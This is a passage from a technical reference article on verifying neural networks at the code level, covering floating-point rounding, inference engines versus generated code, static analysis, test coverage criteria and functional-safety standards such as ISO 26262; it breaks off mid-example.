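# Code-level verification of neural networks and its dependence on the implementation

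## What is the code of a neural network, and what does verifying it mean?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights. It takes a list of numbers, such as the pixels of an image or the readings of a few sensors, and returns another list, such as a score for each possible label. During training, an optimisation program runs the function on many examples and gradually adjusts the weights until the outputs are close to the desired ones. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, and the network can run in a data centre, on a phone or in an aircraft.

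Running the function requires software, and software has bugs. Formal verification is the branch of computer science that tries to rule out bugs by mathematical proof, whereas testing only samples the program's behaviour. For a neural network, such a proof can be about either of two things. The real-valued model is the function on paper, defined over real numbers with unlimited precision. The deployed network is the program that runs on given hardware, with its own number format, libraries and order of operations. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) argues that these are different mathematical objects, and that current tools prove things about the real-valued model while safety depends on the deployed network.

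### A network small enough to read

Most networks consist of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products together with a further constant, the bias, and usually passes every sum through a simple nonlinear function. A popular choice for that last step is ReLU, which returns a positive number unchanged and returns zero for anything else. Two ReLU units are enough to compute the distance between two numbers:

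```
h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)
y  = h1 + h2
```

With x1 = 5 and x2 = 3, h1 is 2, h2 is 0 and y is 2. Swapping the inputs swaps the values of h1 and h2, but y is still 2. At least one of the two units is always zero, so y = |x1 − x2|. This example has the parts of a real neural network, but anyone can state exactly what it should compute, which is rarely possible for real networks.

Here is the same network in C, with the weights as constants:

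```c
float relu(float v) { return v > 0.0f ? v : 0.0f; }

float net(float x1, float x2) {
    float h1 = relu( 1.0f * x1 - 1.0f * x2);
    float h2 = relu(-1.0f * x1 + 1.0f * x2);
    return 1.0f * h1 + 1.0f * h2;
}
```

(The multiplications by 1 are redundant. They stand where the trained weights of a larger network would stand.) The whole network is in those lines. The other common arrangement splits it in two. A file holds the layer sizes and the weights:

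```
layer 1: 2 inputs, 2 outputs, relu
    weights    1  -1
              -1   1
    biases     0   0
layer 2: 2 inputs, 1 output, no relu
    weights    1   1
    biases     0
```

And a general-purpose loop carries out whatever layers the file lists:

```c
for (int l = 0; l < n_layers; l++) {
    for (int i = 0; i < layer[l].n_out; i++) {
        float s = layer[l].bias[i];
        for (int j = 0; j < layer[l].n_in; j++)
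            s += layer[l].weight[i][j] * in[j];
        out[i] = layer[l].relu ? relu(s) : s;
    }
    swap(&in, &out);
}
```

The loop contains nothing specific to absolute differences. Changing the −1 in the first row of the file to 1 makes the same loop compute ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1). Reviewing only the code therefore shows how the program evaluates a layer, but not what this network computes.

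### From training to machine code

Real projects have more stages than this, and what counts as code or data changes between them. Training usually happens in a framework such as PyTorch or TensorFlow, where the code is typically a Python program that describes the layers. The weights are data, stored in memory as arrays that training repeatedly overwrites.

The next step is to export the network to a model file. Current network verifiers generally take files in the ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) format as input. ONNX describes a network as a graph in which each node names an operator, such as a matrix product, a convolution or ReLU. Each node is listed after any nodes whose outputs it uses. Named arrays called initializers hold the weights, sometimes in a separate file. The example would need a matrix product, a ReLU and a second matrix product. The file is all data, so it contains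 the name of the ReLU operator but no processor instructions for computing it. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) points out that the format also lacks a formal semantics.

Whoever runs the file chooses how it becomes a running program. The ONNX specification allows for a runtime that interprets the model, a generator that translates it into code, a hardware implementation, or a mixture of these.

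An inference engine is a general-purpose program that reads a model file and executes the network in it, much as the loop above does. David, Duke and colleagues (2020), in *TensorFlow Lite Micro*, describe one for microcontrollers whose execution code stays the same from model to model. The engine steps through the file's list of operations, looks up the routine for each operator and calls it, so the data determine which code runs. They chose this design so that developers could update a model in the field by replacing one file. On an Arm microcontroller, stepping through the list and looking up routines took less than 0.1% of the running time for a model that detects people in images, and 3 to 4% for a small keyword detector. Many such devices have no file system, so the developer converts the model file into a C array and compiles it into the program. The weights are then part of the source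 code, but a loop still reads them as data.

A code generator produces something closer to the first C listing. *MicroFlow* (2024) turns a model into Rust source code, which the Rust compiler builds together with a small runtime library. The company emmtrix offers a tool that translates ONNX files into C and advertises the result as readable enough for certification and code review. With generated code, layer sizes and weights are spread through the executable, and changing the model means replacing the executable. According to *EdgeMark* (2025), TensorFlow Lite, now LiteRT, turns a trained network into a file that a developer can either run with LiteRT's interpreter or convert further into code for the target device.

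Under both arrangements the arithmetic happens in kernels, low-level routines that carry out one or more operators on a particular processor. Kernels are code in the ordinary sense, though the person who trained the network rarely wrote them. In TensorFlow Lite Micro, one tag in the build command swaps the plain reference kernels for versions optimised for Arm chips. This cut a run of the person detector from about 19 million processor cycles to under 5 million, using the same model file. ONNX Runtime, an engine for a wider range of machines, can divide a single graph among several hardware-specific libraries.

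Deep learning compilers also rewrite the network before any kernel runs. In the usual process, described in *Deep Learning Compilers* (Wen, Wang and Jiao, 2026), the compiler reads the model into a graph, simplifies the graph, and lowers it in steps to operations that suit the target hardware. A conventional compiler then produces the machine code. Operator fusion merges several operators into one kernel, as a compiler might do with the subtraction and the ReLU in the example. Constant folding computes in advance whatever depends only on constants, so the numbers in the shipped program may differ from those that training produced. Quantisation replaces the network's numbers with lower-precision ones, often 8-bit integers, and generally changes the function that the network computes.

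The final machine code for a graphics processor (GPU) may not exist when the developer ships the program. An executable for NVIDIA GPUs can contain machine code for several chip models, along with code in an intermediate language called PTX, according to NVIDIA's *The CUDA platform*. NVIDIA's *Developer Tools & Techniques* explains that a compiler in the graphics driver can translate the PTX for the machine's chip while the application runs. A network's implementation is the particular code, compiler, libraries and hardware used to run it, so two machines that received identical files can have different implementations.

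### Rounding, and why the order of addition matters

Those differences would matter less if computers did exact arithmetic. Mainstream frameworks typically default to binary32, the 32-bit floating-point format of the IEEE 754 standard (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025, *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*). A binary32 number has one bit for its sign, eight for its exponent and 23 for its significand, which holds its digits. The leading binary digit of a normal number is always 1 and isn't stored, so the number effectively has 24 significant binary digits. When a result does not fit, the processor rounds it to a nearby number that does.

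Binary32 represents every whole number up to 2^24, or 16,777,216, exactly, but just above that it represents only the even ones. 2^24 + 1 falls halfway between two representable numbers, and the standard's default rule rounds it to 2^24. Szász and colleagues use this in a very short demonstration, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24. Summed from left to right, this gives 0 in binary32, because the 1 is lost in the first step, and 1 in binary64, the 64-bit format with 52 bits of significand. Reordering the sum as 2^24 − 2^24 + 1 gives 1 in binary32 as well. The same problem occurs in binary64 with larger numbers, where 2^53 + 1 − 2^53, summed from left to right, can give 0.

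Floating-point addition is not associative, so (a + b) + c and a + (b + c) can differ. This does not affect the |x1 − x2| network, because each of its sums has only two terms that can be non-zero, and swapping two terms does not change the result. The network can still produce rounding errors. At x1 = 2^24 and x2 = −1, the true distance is 16,777,217, but the program in binary32 returns 16,777,216.

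A unit in a larger network may add up thousands of products, and the formula for a layer doesn't specify the order. A conventional processor may add them one after another, while a GPU may split the sum across thousands of lanes and combine the partial results, as *OPEN-1B* (2026), a report on an auditable training run, explains. GPU libraries also choose among many kernels according to the chip and the shape of the matrices. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) adds that the matrix units in NVIDIA's chips truncate some intermediate results in ways that are not officially documented and that vary between chip generations. *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026) reports that on both processors and GPUs, the hardware and the runtime's choice of kernel, rather than the model's author, determine the summation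 order. A program can thus be deterministic, giving identical results on every run on one machine, and still give different results on another. The results often differ only in the last few digits, which may have no practical effect, but an attacker can design a network in which such a difference has a large effect.

### Specifications, proofs and counterexamples

A verifier needs a specification, a precise statement of what the program or network must do. For networks, it commonly requires that for every input satisfying a precondition P, the output satisfies a postcondition Q. Cordeiro and colleagues give an example from ACAS Xu, an old benchmark in which a network advises an aircraft on avoiding collisions. If another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, the network must not advise "clear of conflict". For the small network, one might require that y lies between 0 and 200 whenever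 x1 and x2 lie between −100 and 100. An input that satisfies P but whose output violates Q is a counterexample, and one is enough to show that the network does not meet the specification.

Testing runs the program on chosen inputs to look for counterexamples. This captures the program's actual behavior, including rounding, but only for those inputs. The example takes two binary32 numbers, so it has 2^64 possible input pairs, and testing them all at a billion runs per second would take nearly six centuries.

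A network verifier covers all the inputs at once, working from the weights and the architecture, usually over real numbers. In the example, it could consider two cases, with y equal to x1 − x2 where x1 ≥ x2 and to x2 − x1 otherwise. Both expressions are linear, and the bound of 200 follows immediately. Every further ReLU can double the number of cases, and for the most popular architectures and properties the problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every instance quickly.

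A software verifier takes program code instead, and tries to prove or refute assertions in it under the rules of machine arithmetic. It and a network verifier can give different results for what looks like the same claim, and both can be correct. For example, y = |x1 − x2| holds for the real-valued model but not for the C program in binary32, where x1 = 2^24, x2 = −1 is a counterexample. Manino and colleagues give an example using SoftSign, x / (|x| + 1), a function used in practice. SoftSign never decreases over the real numbers as x increases, but in binary32, raising x from 15 to about 15.000003 lowers the result from 0.9375 to about 0.93749994.

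A verifier may answer "true", "false" or "unknown". It is sound if every property it declares proved holds, and complete if it proves every property that holds. Either is trivial to achieve alone, since a tool that always answers "unknown" is sound and one that always answers "true" is complete. Soundness is also relative to a particular object, so a tool can be sound for the real-valued model and still declare a property proved that the deployed network violates. Szász and colleagues call the guarantee that covers the deployed network practical soundness.

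### Two questions about one wrong answer

Suppose somebody enters 5 and 3 into the example and gets 8 instead of 2. Either the program or the training could be at fault, and the user would see the same 8. In the first case, the model file is right, but a code generator dropped a minus sign, so the C code computes ReLU(x1 + x2) instead of the trained function, ReLU(x1 − x2). In the second case, training settled on a weight of 1 where −1 belongs, so the program correctly computes the trained function, but that function is not the one anybody wanted.

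Checking whether the program computes the trained function means comparing the two, which doesn't require knowing what a value such as a distance represents. The comparison needs a reference and, because of rounding, usually a tolerance. The reference is often another program. For example, emmtrix aims for outputs "comparable to ONNX Runtime", which is a weaker standard than agreement with the mathematical function.

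Checking whether the trained function is the one wanted requires a specification from outside the network. The example is misleading because its specification is easy to write, whereas no one can write down a formula for which arrays of pixels show a pedestrian. Researchers therefore verify only some of the properties they want, most often robustness, which requires that small changes to an input not change its label. Robustness doesn't guarantee correct labels, since a network that gives every image the same label is perfectly robust.

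Proving a property of the program directly also leaves the two questions separate. For example, a program that always returns 0 satisfies the requirement that y lie between 0 and 200 for every input and in any number format, but it computes neither the trained function nor the wanted one.

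## Which code checks apply to which implementation?

Most established methods for reviewing, analysing and testing critical software also work on code that runs a neural network. How much they establish depends largely on where the weights are stored. In standalone generated C, the weights are constants in the source code that the tools analyse. With an inference engine, they are in a separate file that most code checks do not cover. Even in generated C, though, a tool that looks for coding errors would not flag a weight whose only fault is an incorrect value.

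To compare the methods, suppose the second unit of the |x1 − x2| network has weights twice as large as they should be, so that h2 = ReLU(2(x2 − x1)). The program then returns the right distance when x1 is at least x2, and double the right distance otherwise. It still compiles without warnings and runs without crashing.

### Inspection, coding rules and flow analysis

In an inspection, people read the code, usually against a checklist and the design. In network code they can find a loop that stops one element early, a bias that the program never adds, or an activation function on the wrong layer. A reader of the generated C would probably find the doubled weights too, because the two units should mirror each other. That works only because the network is tiny and its purpose is obvious. In a trained network, a 2 looks like any other weight. The largest network in the benchmark by Manino and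 colleagues has 170,000 parameters, which would fill 3,400 pages at fifty constants to a page. A script can compare those constants with the model file far more reliably than a person can, but a match only shows that the code generator copied them correctly.

Salay and Czarnecki (2018) conclude in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* that inspection requires a model that people can interpret. They add that a reader may not even need a specification to inspect such a model, since everybody knows enough about pedestrians to recognise bad logic in a pedestrian detector.

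Coding rules restrict how programmers may write code. MISRA C is a widely used set for the C language, and ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, lists ten design principles for source code, including no recursion, no unconditional jumps and no implicit type conversions. Generated network code can satisfy most of these easily, since it consists mainly of arithmetic on fixed-size arrays inside loops with constant bounds. The rule on conversions matters most for quantised networks. An 8-bit integer holds values from −128 to 127, so a sum of 130 stored in one typically becomes −126. Manino and colleagues mention a conversion error that destroyed a $370 million rocket in flight. Code that follows every coding rule can still contain a wrong constant, such as 2 instead of 1.

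Control-flow analysis works out which parts of a program can run after which, and can find unreachable code or loops that never end. Data-flow analysis tracks where each variable gets its value and where the program uses it, and can find reads of uninitialised memory and results that nothing uses. Data flow is usually more interesting for networks, because the order of the steps barely varies with the input, but engines commonly reuse one block of memory for several layers. If one layer overwrites an array that a later layer still needs, the output will be wrong but the program won't crash. Neither analysis would report the doubled weights, because the program still reads them from the constants and uses them in the right places.

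### Run-time errors

A static analyser examines a program without running it. It can look for run-time errors by working out which values each variable might take and reporting any operation that could fail for some of them. It usually checks for out-of-bounds array accesses, overflow, division by zero, and operations that produce NaN, the floating-point code for "not a number". In floating-point arithmetic, the last three do not stop the program by default. An overflow or 1/0 gives infinity, while 0/0 and ∞ − ∞ give NaN.

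Whether a NaN reaches the output depends on the implementation. In C, both NaN > 0 and NaN < 0 are false. The ReLU from the first C listing, `v > 0.0f ? v : 0.0f`, therefore turns a NaN into 0 before the next layer receives it. A ReLU written as `if (v < 0.0f) v = 0.0f;` passes the NaN on. Checking the final output for NaN may therefore reveal an error in a program that uses the second ReLU but miss the same error in one that uses the first.

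Interval analysis, one of the simplest forms of static analysis, represents each variable by its lowest and highest possible values. If x1 and x2 lie between −100 and 100, then x1 − x2 lies between −200 and 200. In the correct network, h1 and h2 both lie between 0 and 200, and y between 0 and 400. This rules out an overflow, since binary32 goes up to about 3.4 × 10^38. But it does not prove that y is at most 200, because the analysis treats h1 and h2 separately and so misses that one of them is always zero. Software verifiers that prove assertions in C can reason about such connections, but need more computation. With the doubled weights, the upper limit for y rises to 600, which is still far too small to overflow, so an analyser looking for run-time errors would report nothing.

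An engine gives the analyser less information, because the layer sizes and all the weights used in its general-purpose loop come from the model file. The analyser must either allow for any file or make assumptions about it. If a file declared three inputs for a layer whose predecessor has two outputs, the loop would read past the valid data. Proving the loop safe therefore requires a loader that rejects such files, whether they are faulty or malicious.

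Some results hold for all weights. The product of two 8-bit integers is at most 2^14, or 16,384, so a 32-bit integer can accumulate 131,071 such products without overflowing, if we ignore the bias. Given the largest layer an engine accepts, an analysis can rule out overflow once for every model.

Deep learning frameworks are much harder to analyse. Shiri Harzevili, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Static Bug Detection for Machine Learning Libraries*, ran five popular analysers on versions of mlpack, MXNet, PyTorch and TensorFlow that contained 410 known security bugs. The tools found six of them, or about 1.5% (the abstract gives 0.01%, apparently a slip). In earlier work cited in the paper, such tools found between 20% and 53% of the bugs in other real-world programs. To find one of the buffer overflows in TensorFlow, an analyser needed to recognise a TensorFlow-specific macro and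 then track the number of dimensions of a tensor (a multidimensional array) from the user's call to the backend. None of the five could do this. All five are publicly available, so the result doesn't show how well commercial analysers would do.

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Rise From The Ashes*, argue that many framework bugs occur at the boundary between programming languages. One of their examples is EmbeddingBag, a PyTorch operator that takes an input and a list of offsets. Its Python interface requires the offsets to be one-dimensional when the input is, but the C++ code behind it did not enforce this. A Python analyser misses the bug because it can't follow the call into C++, and a C++ analyser misses it because the rule is in the Python code.

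Their tool, PHOENIX, uses language models to record how properties such as shape and number type pass between Python, C++ and the GPU code, and then look for mismatches. It found 31 new bugs in PyTorch, of which the maintainers confirmed 26. The dynamic testing tools in the comparison missed 30 of the 31. This is good evidence that the tool finds bugs, but a language model's failure to find a mismatch does not prove there is none.

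Testing also finds framework errors that don't cause crashes. FlowMuT, the tool in *Grounding Deep Learning Framework Testing in Data Flow* (2026), detected 79 bugs, compared with 28 for the best competing tool. Its developers submitted 55 new bug reports, 18 of which described silent changes to values or gradients. The PyTorch cases involved compiled execution and included integer overflow and five unexpected NaNs or infinities. Such counts may overstate the number of errors. *Deep Learning Framework Testing via Heuristic Guidance Based on Multiple Model Measurements* (2025) reports 19 crashes and 175 "NaN & inconsistency bugs", but some of the 175 may be disagreements in which no framework is clearly wrong, because the listed causes include operators that are random by design and differences between the frameworks' implementations.

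### Numerical defects in the graph

A numerical failure can also come from the network's architecture, and correct engine code will then reproduce it. A check for such failures can run on the graph of operators, before any C code exists. *Reliability Assurance for Deep Neural Network Architectures Against Numerical Defects* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) defines a numerical defect as an operator that some valid input and valid weights can push outside its safe range. Users of the paper's tool, RANUM, must specify the valid inputs and weights.

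One of their examples is a program that computes two scores, applies softmax and takes logarithms of the result. Softmax turns scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. Suppose that the two inputs, the weights and the biases all lie between −10 and 10:

1. Each product lies between −100 and 100, so the sum of two products lies between −200 and 200.
2. Adding the bias extends this to between −210 and 210.
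3. In binary32, softmax returns values from 0 to 1, including both ends.
4. The logarithm of 0 is undefined, so RANUM flags the logarithm.

Over the real numbers, softmax never returns exactly 0, so there would be nothing to flag, but the failure does occur in binary32. RANUM found weights of 5 and −5, biases of 0.9 and −0.9, and inputs of 10 and −10, which give scores of 100.9 and −100.9. The smaller softmax output should be about 2 × 10^−88, but the smallest positive binary32 number is about 1.4 × 10^−45, so the program rounds the output to 0 and then takes its logarithm.

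Li and colleagues tested RANUM on 63 real architectures with 79 known defects, and it detected all 79. An older static analyser, DEBAR, detected 48. The 31 it missed were in PyTorch programs with dynamic graphs, which DEBAR can't handle. Both tools took at most three seconds per case.

Interval analysis flags any failure it cannot rule out, so some flags may be false alarms. RANUM therefore also tries to generate a training example and an input that together cause the failure, which worked in 733 of 790 runs. It then suggests a fix that limits the inputs, the weights or the values that reach an operator. Li and colleagues judged these fixes at least as good as the developers' own in 37 of 40 cases.

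Before deployment, the actual weights are known, so the same kind of analysis could use them instead of a range. This might remove some flags, but only for that set of weights. A retrained model with the same architecture would need a new analysis.

*Automatically Detecting Numerical Instability in Machine Learning Applications via Soft Assertions* (2025) uses fuzzing, which runs a program on many automatically generated inputs. It found all 79 of the same defects and another 13 in 15 real-world programs. One was in a program that detects tumours in brain scans, where numerical instability led to wrong predictions. Fuzzing produces an input that demonstrates the failure, but unlike a sound static analysis, it can't show that no such input exists.

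### Tensor shapes

A tensor's shape is the list of its sizes, such as 64 × 784 for a batch of 64 images with 784 pixels each. Operators require inputs with compatible shapes. For example, a layer that returns 120 numbers can't feed a layer that expects 80. In Python, such errors usually appear only when the program reaches the operator, which may be hours into training.

PyTea, presented in *A Static Analyzer for Detecting Tensor Shape Errors* (Jhoo, Park and colleagues, 2021), looks for shape errors before the program runs. It translates PyTorch code into a small language that mainly describes what happens to shapes, follows the possible paths through the program, and collects the conditions that each operator imposes. Z3, an automatic solver, then determines whether any input could violate those conditions. If this takes too long, PyTea returns "don't know".

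Some of these errors are easy to miss in ordinary testing. If the number of training images isn't a multiple of 64, the last batch is smaller than the others, and a program that requires batches of 64 crashes at the end of its first pass through the data. A program that has only processed monochrome images may crash on its first colour image, which has three times as many numbers.

Following every path can take a lot of computation. A network with 24 blocks that each choose randomly between two routes has 2^24 paths, or about 16.8 million. PyTea discards a path when it can show that the choice makes no difference to the result. It also assumes that the user supplies exact command-line arguments and that only loops over the data have unknown length. Jhoo and colleagues ran it on projects from the official PyTorch repository and on faulty code from Stack Overflow, and report that it detected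 each shape error within a few seconds.

A programming language can also do the checking itself. *Compile-Time Tensor Shape Checking via Staged Shape-Dependent Types* (2026) considers a function that stacks matrices B, C and B vertically and multiplies A by the result. B and C must have the same number of columns, and if B has p rows and C has r, A must have 2p + r columns. With dependent types, which can refer to values such as p and r, the compiler can check these conditions before the program starts.

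In generated C, the shapes become array sizes and loop bounds, so a mistake that would cause a shape error in Python may cause an out-of-bounds access instead. An engine has to check the shapes whenever it loads a file. None of these checks would find the doubled weights, because doubling the weights doesn't change the size of their arrays.

### Structural coverage, and one defect in three programs

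Structural coverage measures how much of the code a set of tests exercises. Statement coverage is the share of statements that the tests execute. Branch coverage is the share of branch outcomes that the tests exercise, so full coverage of an `if` requires one test in which its condition is true and one in which it is false.

Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) is stricter, and the aviation standard DO-178C requires it for the most critical software. A decision is the whole true-or-false expression that controls a branch, and its conditions are the individual comparisons in it. Under MC/DC, every decision and every condition must take both values, and the tests must show that each condition can change the decision on its own. A convolution, for instance, may check whether a pixel lies inside the image:

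```c
if (row >= 0 && row < height && col >= 0 && col < width)
```

Branch coverage needs one pixel inside the image and one outside. MC/DC needs five, one inside and one beyond each edge, so it is more likely to reveal a mistake at the bottom edge. A ReLU's decision has only one condition, so MC/DC requires no more tests there than branch coverage does.

The defective network shows how much the result can depend on the way someone wrote the code. Here is its first layer as a loop, with weights of 1 and −1 for the first unit and −2 and 2 for the second:

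```c
for (int i = 0; i < 2; i++) {
    float s = w[i][0] * x[0] + w[i][1] * x[1];
    if (s < 0.0f) s = 0.0f;
    h[i] = s;
}
```

On the input (1, 0), the first unit's sum is 1, so the program skips the assignment after the `if`. The second unit's sum is −2, so the program executes the assignment. This one test covers every statement and both outcomes of the branch. Its output, 1, is correct, so neither the coverage nor the result gives a reason to write a second test.

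Now the same function, unrolled:

```c
float h1 = x1 - x2;
if (h1 < 0.0f) h1 = 0.0f;
float h2 = 2.0f * (x2 - x1);
if (h2 < 0.0f) h2 = 0.0f;
return h1 + h2;
```

The input (1, 0) now covers only one outcome of each `if`. The first condition is true only when x1 is less than x2, as in (0, 1). For that input, the program returns 2, but the correct output is 1. Barring overflow, any test set with full branch coverage would expose the defect, as long as someone checks the outputs against the correct answers.

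A third programmer might use the library function `fmaxf`, which returns the larger of two numbers:

```c
float h1 = fmaxf(x1 - x2, 0.0f);
float h2 = fmaxf(2.0f * (x2 - x1), 0.0f);
return h1 + h2;
```

This source code has no branches. Any single test executes all of it, and branch coverage and MC/DC have nothing to measure.

All three programs compute the same wrong function. Generated C doesn't always make branch coverage a stricter test. The first C listing in this reference calls a single `relu` function twice, so the input (1, 0) gives its one decision full branch coverage, as it does for the loop. The compiler can also change the number of branches. Common desktop and server processors have an instruction that returns the larger of two floating-point numbers, and a compiler may replace the `if` with it, which leaves a branch to cover in the source but not in the machine code. Or the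 compiler may copy the `relu` function into both places where the program calls it, so that one branch in the source becomes two in the binary.

Even on the unrolled program, branch coverage gives only weak protection. Suppose both −1 weights were 0, so that the program computes ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2). The tests (1, 0) and (−1, −1) cover both outcomes of each `if`, and the program returns the correct distances, 1 and 0. But for the input (5, 3) it returns 8 instead of 2.

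### Coverage of neurons instead of code

In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) measured code coverage on real networks. For most of them, one randomly chosen input executed 100% of the code but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons (the network's units). They therefore proposed measuring neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold in at least one test. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes neuron coverage as the counterpart of statement coverage.

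For the same network, tests and threshold, neuron coverage doesn't depend on how the programmer wrote the ReLU, apart from rounding near the threshold. With a threshold of zero, the input (1, 0) activates only h1, so covering h2 requires an input such as (0, 1), which would expose the doubled weights in all three programs. But the network ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2) would still pass, because the two inputs together activate both of its hidden neurons and it returns the correct answer of 1 for each.

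A tester also has to know the right output, and for an image, that may require a person to look at it. Pei and colleagues avoided this by running several networks trained for the same task and searching for inputs on which they disagree. They found thousands of errors in 15 networks. One driving network steered correctly in one image but into a guard rail in a slightly darker version of it. The search also aimed for high neuron coverage, and its inputs achieved on average 34.4% more coverage than the same number of random inputs.

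Others have adapted MC/DC. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) describes the DeepCover criteria, which treat neurons in consecutive layers somewhat like conditions and decisions. It is unclear whether covering more neurons helps find more errors. *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors* (2022) cites research in which taking neuron coverage into account reduced the number of test inputs found. The errors found in *DeepXplore* don't settle the question, because the search for disagreements may account for most of them.

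### The methods by implementation

The table shows how the conventional methods apply to five ways of running a network. An ahead-of-time compiled binary here means machine code that a deep learning compiler produced from the model, with no C source to review. An FPGA (field-programmable gate array) is a chip whose circuits the developer can configure, usually in a hardware description language.

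| Method | Standalone generated C | Inference engine plus model file | Ahead-of-time compiled binary | Python framework on a GPU | FPGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | All code and weights readable, but too many weights to judge | Engine readable; the model is a graph and a mass of numbers | Disassembled machine code only | Short Python program on top of huge, partly closed libraries | Hardware description, or the C code from which a tool generated it |
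| Coding rules | Apply to the generated code | Apply to the engine only | Not applicable without source | Apply to the Python program and open libraries separately | Separate rules for hardware languages |
| Control and data flow | Largely fixed and visible | Must allow for every graph that the engine accepts | Needs reconstruction from machine code | Hard to follow across languages | Paths of signals through the circuit |
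| Run-time errors | Analysis can use the actual weights and a stated input range | Proof needs assumptions about the file | Possible with binary analysis, but harder | Mostly bug finding and testing | Mainly overflow of the chosen number widths |
| Tensor shapes | Now array sizes and loop bounds | Loader must check each file | Often fixed during compilation | Shape analysers such as PyTea | Fixed in buffers and connections |
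| Structural coverage | Depends on unrolling and on how the code computes ReLU | Mostly measures the engine | Counts machine-code branches; ReLU may have none | One input may cover all the Python code | Coverage of the hardware description in simulation |

The biggest practical trade-off is in the engine column. A team can inspect, analyse and test an engine once and then use it for many models, which justifies more effort than any single model would. But the team also has to support a broader claim, that the engine is safe for every file it accepts. A test set built around one model can leave much of the engine unexecuted, because that model may use only a few of the operators.

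Each new model is then data that none of these checks has covered. If a new file contains the doubled weights, the engine's source code, binary and coverage figures do not change, and the earlier evidence about the engine remains valid. With generated C, the new weights do change the source code, which triggers another review in most safety-critical projects. The review may still miss the error, because the tools do not flag a 2 as an error.

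A new model file therefore needs its own checks. A loader can verify that the shapes fit together, that the engine supports every operator and that no weight is NaN or infinite. A checksum can confirm that the file is the one the training team released. Comparing outputs with those of a reference program on the same inputs can reveal faults in the conversion or the kernels. If training itself produced the doubled weights, the reference program will also double the distance. Only a test against known distances, or a check against a specification of the desired function, can find that error.

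### What the functional-safety standards ask for

ISO 26262 constrains manufacturers' choice among these methods. It assigns each safety requirement one of four levels, from A for the lowest risk to D for the highest, and recommends software methods for each level. In *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki counted 75 techniques in the part on software, 34 of which apply to individual units of code. They sorted the 34 by whether each works unchanged on a machine-learning component, works after some adaptation, or doesn't apply.

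About 40% of the checks did not apply at all. For example, the rule against multiple uses of a variable name has no meaning for a trained model. Walk-throughs, in which people go through the code together, would need to be adapted. Many black-box tests work unchanged, as does fault injection, in which a tester can change weights at random or break connections.

The 2018 report by Salay and Czarnecki lists 83 methods, eight more than the earlier count, which appears to have left out the eight coding guidelines. Salay and Czarnecki rate the design principles for source code as inapplicable. They describe control-flow and data-flow analysis as specific to code, but suggest that something similar could work on a network's structure. For structural coverage, they point to neuron coverage and the adapted form of MC/DC as alternatives that serve the same purpose.

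Salay and Czarnecki also calculated how many of the verification and testing methods remain usable when something is missing. They gave a highly recommended method twice the weight of a recommended one and averaged over the four levels:

| | Verification methods that remain | Testing methods that remain |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the component | 50% | 52% |
| A specification, but people can't interpret the component | 26% | 97% |

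They give no score for a component that lacks both, which is the usual situation for a network that recognises pedestrians.

These ratings concern the trained model rather than the program that runs it. In the 2017 paper, a programmed component is written in a programming language, by hand or by a code generator, and a machine-learning component is a trained model. A network in generated C fits both definitions. A tool can check its variable names, but the naming rule is meant to help people understand the code, and that purpose is largely lost when most of the content is in the weights. Salay and colleagues recommend, for much the same reason, that the standard specify techniques by their purpose.

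The 2018 report also rates back-to-back testing between a model and its code as inapplicable. That may be right if the trained model is the final product, but for a deployed network, running the model file and the generated code on the same inputs is one of the most direct ways to check whether the program computes the trained function. Another requirement suits deployed networks equally well: if the tests run in a different environment from the finished product, the developers must analyse the differences, including those between source and object code. For example, a compiler may remove the `if` from a ReLU.

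Both assessments use the first edition of ISO 26262, from 2011. The second edition, published in December 2018, is still a standard for malfunctions. Its companion, ISO 21448, covers systems that are unsafe even without a malfunction, for instance because an algorithm has limited ability to recognise what a camera shows. The division between the two standards roughly matches the difference between a program that fails to compute the trained function and a trained function that behaves badly.

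Guidance specific to AI is more recent. ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), describes methods and risk factors for using AI inside a safety function, using conventional safety functions to protect AI-controlled equipment, and using AI to develop safety functions. As a technical report, it sets no requirements.

A successor, TS 22440, has three parts. The first is meant to set requirements, and ISO/IEC registered it as a project in May 2024. The second, according to ISO/IEC's *New Work Item Proposal*, provides guidance on the same three situations, and the third gives examples. ISO/IEC closed the comment period on a committee draft of the third part in April 2026, but that draft is still some way from publication.

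For road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800 has been available since December 2024. It covers unsafe behaviour caused by errors and hardware faults in AI components, and outputs that aren't good enough.

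## Why can a proof about the mathematical model fail for the running program?

Because of rounding, a program's outputs tend to differ slightly from those of the real-valued model that a network verifier analyzes. A proof about the model fails for the running program when the rounding error exceeds the margin by which the property holds, either because the margin is tiny or because the error is unusually large. Usually the error is harmless. For example, if a verifier proves that an output stays below 150 and the specification allows 200, an error in the seventh digit makes no difference.

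Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity treat the deployed network as a function of both its input and its environment. The real-valued model has one output, f(x), for each input x. The deployed network outputs f(x, E), where the environment E is the number format, the order of operations and anything else about the software and hardware that affects the result. If the environment varies between runs, the same x can produce different outputs.

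Many verifiers compute a lower and an upper bound for each output over a whole region of inputs. The bounds are theoretically sound if they contain f(x) for every x in the region. They are practically sound if they contain every value that the deployed network can return for those inputs in its environment. Verifiers also run in floating point, and carefully written ones round their bounds outwards so that their own rounding errors can't make the bounds too narrow. Outward rounding only secures theoretical soundness, because it doesn't account for the rounding errors of the deployed network, which runs in a different program.

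### How the order of addition affects a proof

Take again the sum 2^24 + 1 − 2^24, for which a binary32 program that adds from left to right returns 0 instead of 1. Suppose an interval analysis computes bounds for it in binary32, rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up. Going from left to right, it finds the following:

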